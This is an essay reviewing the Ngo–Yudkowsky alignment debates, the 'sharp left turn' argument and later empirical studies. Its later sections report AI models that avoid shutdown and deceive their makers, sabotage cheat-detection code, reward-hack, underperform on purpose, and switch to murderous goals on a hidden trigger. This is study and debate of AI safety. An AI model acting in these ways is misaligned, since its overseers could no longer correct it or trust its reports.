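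In his document of 25 September, Ngo estimated how much "competent power" such measures would take, though he called the results "wild speculations". He guessed that the US and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. He compared a ban on highly autonomous AIs to the fight against climate change, and a joint US–China project to the Apollo programme, which cost about $156 billion in 2019 dollars.

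Yudkowsky thought the first of these would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, because AI is profitable and the US would have to threaten its own allies. Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which depends on machines from ASML. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat and said that locking down AI chips might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, not the Second, though he was still unsure how long the lockdown would last. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world would take between two and ten years to replace them.

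Ngo expected governments and wider society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He decided this was too little to justify his initial optimism about governance. He found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, but he left the debate thinking AI was riskier than he had believed.

### The October talk

On 4 October Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much shallow thinking can achieve. Ngo argued that before AGI arrives, AIs will be better at scientific research than the least able humans. Those humans are also general intelligences and not very different from Einstein, so he thought it would be surprising if the limits of narrow AI fell in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky suspected the limits fell below the whole human range.

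Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find an experiment whose result they would predict differently. Ngo proposed giving someone of low ability an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as whether a price rises or falls when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that rearranging sentences about economics has little to do with science. He said that even a model that could debate a professor competently would not need any ability to do science if its points came from the internet. Ngo replied that this made it hard to find tests on which they disagreed in advance. He was right, and this is a weakness in the idea of "depth", because in 2021 neither of them could say how to measure it by anything less than a major discovery.

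They made more progress when Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky listed throwing away old generalisations, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in areas where simulating a billion training examples was impractical. He asked why something that powerful would fail to notice humans, or itself. AlphaFold failed to, he said, because it lacked both the concepts and the machinery to invent them. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", though he expected people to find clever ways of getting more work out of narrow systems. The argument made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp jump at general intelligence, but he also expected a longer wait before that point, with more time to use narrow AI.

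Yudkowsky admitted that he could imagine being wrong, and that an AI might be a skilful scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Ngo predicted that maths is like the board game Go and "therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky also thought maths was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go.

They ended by discussing politics. Ngo thought people find better ways to control a technology once they know how it works. For example, limiting computing power had become a more obvious option since modern machine learning took over. Yudkowsky said nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI, which would make money until it became powerful enough to kill everyone. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. Yudkowsky thought the great powers might keep control through seven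 years of such progress, but might have to lock down individual GPUs after a larger change of method. Ngo said his next step was probably to come up with concrete governance plans, and that this would take a long time.

### Alexander on tools and agents

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described the debate in terms of tools and agents. A tool AI does one thing, as a chess engine does, while an agent AI plans towards goals. He thought Ngo's side partly repeated an argument by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, for relying on tools. Tools had a good record. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players might give up chess for philosophy, but the engines that later beat them only played chess. Alexander said Drexler had once convinced him, but Yudkowsky's reply had now "unconvinced"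 him.

To explain why, Alexander imagined GPT-∞, which is like GPT-3 but infinitely good at continuing a text. Someone could ask it for a paper that solves alignment, or ask what a malevolent superintelligence would do in the present situation. It would answer the second question correctly, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. If anyone connected that model to its outputs, GPT-∞ would become the agent. Alexander admitted that this was less bad than many scenarios, since GPT-∞ isn't trying to make the connection. He thought Yudkowsky feared that training might make the connection by accident if acting as the agent earned more reward.

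GPT-∞ is perfectly accurate by assumption, so the example can't show how capable a real model must be before this matters. It does show that a tool's safety can depend on how people use it. Since 2022, AI companies have connected language models to web browsers, code and other software so that the models can act as agents.

### The forecasts and the record

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky said that he expected AGI to kill everyone "before self-driving cars are commercialized". Two months later he called this incautious and suggested changing "expect" to "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". The original wording was already doubtful because Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been selling driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix since October 2020. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. On 5 September Yudkowsky had referred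 more carefully to self-driving cars on sale to the mass market, a stricter condition than a taxi service.

Yudkowsky did better when Ngo asked what impressive technology might arrive before the end of the world. He said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations, and Elon Musk's xAI released one in 2025. Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced, and more advanced technology has also arrived.

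It is too early to tell whether Yudkowsky was right to guess that roughly human-level AI would last less than five years before someone could make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the five years end in March 2028, and many people would start the count later. Yudkowsky's guess also assumes that "roughly human-level" is a single stage, but AI has passed humans in some subjects long before others. He had also expected little time between shallow systems and frightening ones, though he said he might be surprised. AI has now been very useful and available to study for several years, which is some evidence for Ngo's view.

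Yudkowsky also doubted that "Stack More Layers", his name for making GPT-3 bigger, would lead to AGI. He expected the dangerous system to have a setting that could be turned up to improve its performance, as some game-playing programs play better when set to search further ahead. Nobody has tested whether making GPT-3 bigger would be enough by itself, because developers also changed the method. Since 2024 they have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train language models to reason at length before replying. These models often do better when given more time to reason, an option GPT-3 lacked. But they are still large neural networks that first learn to predict text, and this approach has taken AI much further than Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

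The clearest result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Williams noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

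Ngo had predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems before AGI. Yudkowsky had commented in the margin that he was "pretty fine with" AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with AI designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. So the proof doesn't count against either of them. It has the form that Yudkowsky's aliens wanted, since a machine can read it and people can't. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). A program can verify a proof that nobody understands, but no such program exists for most questions in alignment research. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about Ngo's favourite pivotal act than it might seem.

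It also provides little evidence about low-agency AI. Ngo imagined a system that understood mathematics deeply but had never acquired the traits it would need to act in the world. DeepMind tried something like this with AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's methods to search for proofs in Lean and helped to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A year later general-purpose language models reached gold. Claude is also a general model. People use it for conversation, programming and mathematics, and it can run as an agent. Companies have mostly built general systems like these rather than a separate one for each kind of task. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction about what people would build first, but customers also want general models, so it doesn't show that developers couldn't have built a narrow mathematical system of the same ability.

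Something similar happened with long-term memory. GPT-3 often became incoherent within a few pages, whereas AI agents now work for many hours on programming and research, and AI companies use them in their own research, including on alignment. Ngo may have been right that an AI would lack this kind of coherence unless developers trained for it, but they did train for it because long tasks are valuable.

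## Whether goals carry over to new situations as well as abilities do

When developers train an AI to pursue goals over long periods, it matters a lot whether the AI keeps those goals in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky expected that its abilities would still work there but its good conduct would fail. Ngo thought that abilities would grow more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and that good conduct might hold up better.

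On 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the account of human origins behind Yudkowsky's claim that the genes for stone tools and scheming also led to nuclear power. Yudkowsky suggested that sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes may have made early humans somewhat cleverer. Eventually they were clever enough that outwitting other humans became an important part of reproducing. Outwitting people requires a model of how they think, and an ape that can model other apes can also model itself. Yudkowsky thought this made human minds reflective, which did much to make them general. Throughout this process, natural selection favored the same thing on the same savannah. If this is right, an AI could acquire a wide range of abilities without training on a wide range of tasks.

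Yudkowsky added that no animal smelts iron to make better claws, useful as they would be, which suggests that narrow ways of doing such things are hard to find. Ngo answered that some things that are hard for evolution to produce, such as wheels, are easy for human engineers, and that humans might likewise make up for what an AI couldn't do if it wasn't very general.

The two men agreed that an example slightly outside the training data would be a fair test for shallow patterns. Yudkowsky wanted to say that GPT-4, which didn't exist yet, might be able to multiply 27 by 18 but not find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. But he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that these two tasks were close together.

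In his document of 25 September, Ngo argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum. To memorise more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he couldn't claim to have predicted their success. Yudkowsky accepted this mechanism but thought GPT-3's design might stop short of human depth, just as earlier kinds of neural network had stopped short of patterns that GPT-3's design could learn.

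### Chimpanzees

Humans are the obvious evidence against a smooth continuum, since only they, and not chimpanzees, have been to the moon. Ngo doubted that a major change in how brains think could explain this, because the two species have such similar brains and diverged so recently. He explained the gap by three differences. Human brains are three or four times bigger, humans have small adaptations for learning from one another (such as infants' mimicry and attention to language), and they grow up in a rich culture. On this view, chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but evolution did not shape it for technology because they had no body of knowledge to build on.

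Ngo predicted that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning, raised in an equally rich culture, could do a range of manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain. For AI, the consequence is that a model trained on human writing has culture from the start, so it won't later make a leap in ability by acquiring it.

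Carl Shulman pointed out that other abilities might also produce leaps. A mind that makes fewer mistakes per step can follow much longer chains of reasoning. If a plan has 100 steps, a mind that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90. A modest gain in reliability could therefore look like a sudden gain in what an AI can do, even without a new kind of thinking.

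Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture of what separates GPT-like systems from AGI than Ngo supposed, but he would not publish it because it might help people build AGI. That may be a good reason, but it meant readers could examine only Ngo's explanation.

Ngo then applied the argument to an AI that was trained only to answer questions and answered them as well as humans do. He thought getting it to match humans at real-world tasks, without training it for them, would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than teaching adults to reason about a new subject. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, found this unintuitive. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to Barnes much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for this point to support it, and Barnes answered that the aim had been to disagree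 with Ngo, not to defend Yudkowsky.

Barnes's objection looks good now that models first trained to predict text can also act as agents. But this isn't a clean test of Ngo's prediction, because developers gave those models a lot of extra training to act as agents.

### Obedience and genetic fitness

On 5 September Ngo suggested that a mind's rough goal could be "obedience" just as plausibly as making paperclips. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected its obedience to be about as strong as the human survival instinct. People often act against that instinct, but he thought obedience of that strength would be a pretty good starting point.

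Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise *inclusive genetic fitness*, a measure of how well an individual's genes spread, including through relatives who share them. Evolution selected for it relentlessly, yet people use condoms and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Ngo replied that human ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that evolution hadn't given them that goal directly. Yudkowsky answered that even so, optimising hard for one thing produces a desire for things that happened to go with it at the time. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people get enough energy when sugar was scarce.

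The problem is easy to state formally. Let $r(x)$ be the rating that training gives to an outcome $x$, let $g(x)$ be the value the AI itself comes to place on it, and let $T$ be the set of outcomes that occur in training. Good behaviour in training shows at most that

$$g(x) \approx r(x) \quad \text{for } x \in T$$

and many different goals satisfy this while disagreeing about everything outside $T$.

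Ngo's reply weakens the comparison with evolution, because language models do have a concept of obedience. It doesn't refute the comparison, because biologists who understand genetic fitness don't start pursuing it. But biologists learned that concept after evolution had shaped their drives, whereas developers can still reward an AI after it has learned what obedience means.

Yudkowsky also said there were structural reasons why a goal of making paperclips would be easier to train into an AI than obedience. Ngo asked what they were, and Yudkowsky gave the argument about rulebooks and hunter-gatherers before the session ended. When they met again, Ngo proposed starting with something else. The later argument that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning, which Soares illustrated with a laser, was the closest they came to a fuller answer.

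### Three kinds of training

How an AI acquires its goals also depends on how people train it. Ngo expected three training methods to contribute to AGI. In *self-supervised training*, a model learns to predict text, video or other data. In *task-based reinforcement learning*, it gets rewards for doing well on bounded tasks, probably based on human feedback. In *open-ended reinforcement learning*, it gets rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

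Most of the catastrophes Ngo considered likely came from open-ended training, which directly rewards agency. But he thought such training was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals in the real world arrives slowly and rich artificial environments would be hard to build. He expected that by the time people managed it, AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the situation.

Yudkowsky agreed that bounded tasks could be safer, but he attributed this to the bounds rather than the human feedback. He didn't think creating environments would delay anyone for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. As for "a long way away", he agreed that at the current rate of progress "we've got years, plural".

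Since then the boundary has blurred. A programming task that takes an AI a whole day is still bounded, because someone can run the finished program and see whether it works. But the AI has to plan, keep track of its aim and get around obstacles for hours, and rewarding it for success also rewards those behaviors.

### Shah asks why the goals should fail

In November 2021 Rohin Shah summarised the Ngo debate for his newsletter. The resulting discussion, published as Shah and Yudkowsky, contains the most direct argument about goals in the series. In Shah's summary, developers select AIs for doing impressive things, which eventually produces AIs that plan well but doesn't determine what they plan for, and most goals give an AI reason to survive and seek power. Shah agreed that strong planning was a major danger, but he thought there was a real chance that it would end up aimed at something good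 enough without much effort, and that imperfect safeguards would last until AI was strong enough for a pivotal act.

One example in the conversations is an AI that learns to reply to emails and tweets, with users rating its replies. It is too weak to do damage or to fool the people rating it. Its makers then want it to do something powerful, such as building nanomachines. They can't train it on that directly, because the first lethal design would kill everyone who could label it as bad, so they have to hope that what it learned from emails carries over. Yudkowsky expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah saw no particular reason for the AI to be safe, but no great reason for it to be dangerous either.

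Soares suggested that abilities carry over better than goals because every task an AI faces rewards the same habits of accurate thought, so training teaches them repeatedly. Human values, he said, aren't built into the tasks like this and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in the text of the internet, and that learning from human feedback is not so different from learning values. An AGI would already have the relevant concepts from its earlier training, so he wouldn't be shocked if feedback connected its goals to the right concepts. He said he would not have predicted this of GPT-3, which lacked the concepts.

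Shah and Soares also disagreed about what early good behaviour would prove. Shah cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is unsure what humans want and learns it from what they do. Such an AI asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Soares replied that it stops accepting corrections once it is confident about what humans want, so the approach doesn't protect designers who made a mistake in the design. He listed three reasons why a weak AI might accept a correction, all of which look the same from outside: it is corrigible, it wants what is good, or it wants something else and calculates that resisting would get it shut down.

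On 13 November Shah complained that the argument was going in a circle. When he asked why the AI would have bad goals, he often heard that a capable planner with a bad goal would kill people, which he already accepted. Yudkowsky added an answer after that day's conversation had ended. He repeated that optimisation produces goals that only happen to match the target in training, and that the ability to plan carries over much further beyond training than this match does. He also argued that learning the target perfectly would be fatal. Human ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that had learned exactly what produces high ratings would know that it could raise them by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating signal.

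This second argument is a good reason not to let a very powerful AI maximise its ratings without limit, but it is less clear that feedback produces such an AI. Shah had asked why human scientists, who also pursue predictions as a goal, don't take over the world to do better science. Yudkowsky gave what he called "dumb answers", such as that few people are clever enough to have the option and that those who are tend to become ambitious. Shah pointed out that such people have other motives for wanting power.

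### The sharp left turn

Soares gave the worry its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He guessed that at some point an AI would become good at subjects far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and would stop behaving well at the same time. He called this a "sharp left turn". The AI wouldn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

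Soares gave the example of an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose AIs follow instructions in video games, leave a game when certain characters ask them to, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes what Soares called the "sharp left turn", when its abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not, and it starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving its makers. Soares compared general ability to a well that many kinds of training slide an AI into, whatever it is trying to achieve. He saw no similar well pulling it towards what its makers want.

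Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, attacked the comparison with human evolution that supports much of this. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explained the human leap by culture, much as Ngo had. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most animals that learning dies with them. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution:

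$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5}$$

AI developers don't train billions of learners and then throw away what they learned, so they have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on.

Pope also denied that people's use of condoms shows goals failing to carry over to a new environment. He argued that each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. He accepted that AI might still advance very quickly, by doing AI research or gathering its own data. But he listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the methods to clash disastrously with any of the advances. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because advances such as more efficient training were small steps by human researchers,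 and Soares was worried about a large one.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected to Pope's conclusion that people should stop citing evolution altogether when forecasting AI. It argued that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from a comparable case whose workings people understood. The objection seems right on this narrow point. Pope gives good reasons not to expect AI to make a leap of the same kind or size as humans did, but evolution still shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want others.

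### What training has done to real models

In November 2021 Yudkowsky hoped, without much confidence, that the nonprofit Redwood Research would train a language model to avoid violence and find out what it had learned instead. Researchers have since run many experiments on how training a model in one area changes its behavior in others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 requests for code, answered with code that contained security holes the answers didn't mention. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a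 computer security class, the misalignment on unrelated questions disappeared, although the code was just as insecure. So the model seems to have learned the intention behind the code as well as the habit of writing it.

Yudkowsky said on social media that he wouldn't have predicted this result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If training a model on bad code makes it bad in general, then many kinds of good conduct are linked in the model, and training in one might strengthen the others. That is close to what Shah had hoped. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's good conduct. But the same results show that a small amount of training can also undo the good behaviour a company has instilled.

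*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, gives Yudkowsky's side more support. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, even though its abilities carried over to that setting.

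The researchers found that more varied safety training helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped, because the model still cheated but most of its wider misconduct stopped. These tasks were all bounded, so the kind of training that worried Ngo less can also produce bad goals, at least on a small scale.

The best evidence that good conduct can carry over to new situations comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against acting covertly, then tested it in more than 180 environments very different from the training. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often noted in its reasoning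 that it might be being tested, and it behaved worse when the researchers made it less aware of this. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the last of Soares's three reasons for accepting correction.

Later work suggests that the text a model has been trained on affects how further training generalises. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and varied the amount of text about AIs behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. This supports Shah's idea that feedback can build on concepts a model already has. Those concepts can also lead a model to do the opposite of what it was trained to do. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals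 of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot.

Current models are better stand-ins for the AI under dispute than GPT-3 was, because they understand the concepts their makers want them to act on and can carry out long tasks. They therefore provide evidence that good behavior can extend beyond the situations covered in training. But people can still inspect these models' mistakes and retrain them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares were worried about an AI powerful enough to prevent that. Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected AIs to do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would not reassure him. He said he might be reassured by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn,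 but he couldn't specify the levels in advance.
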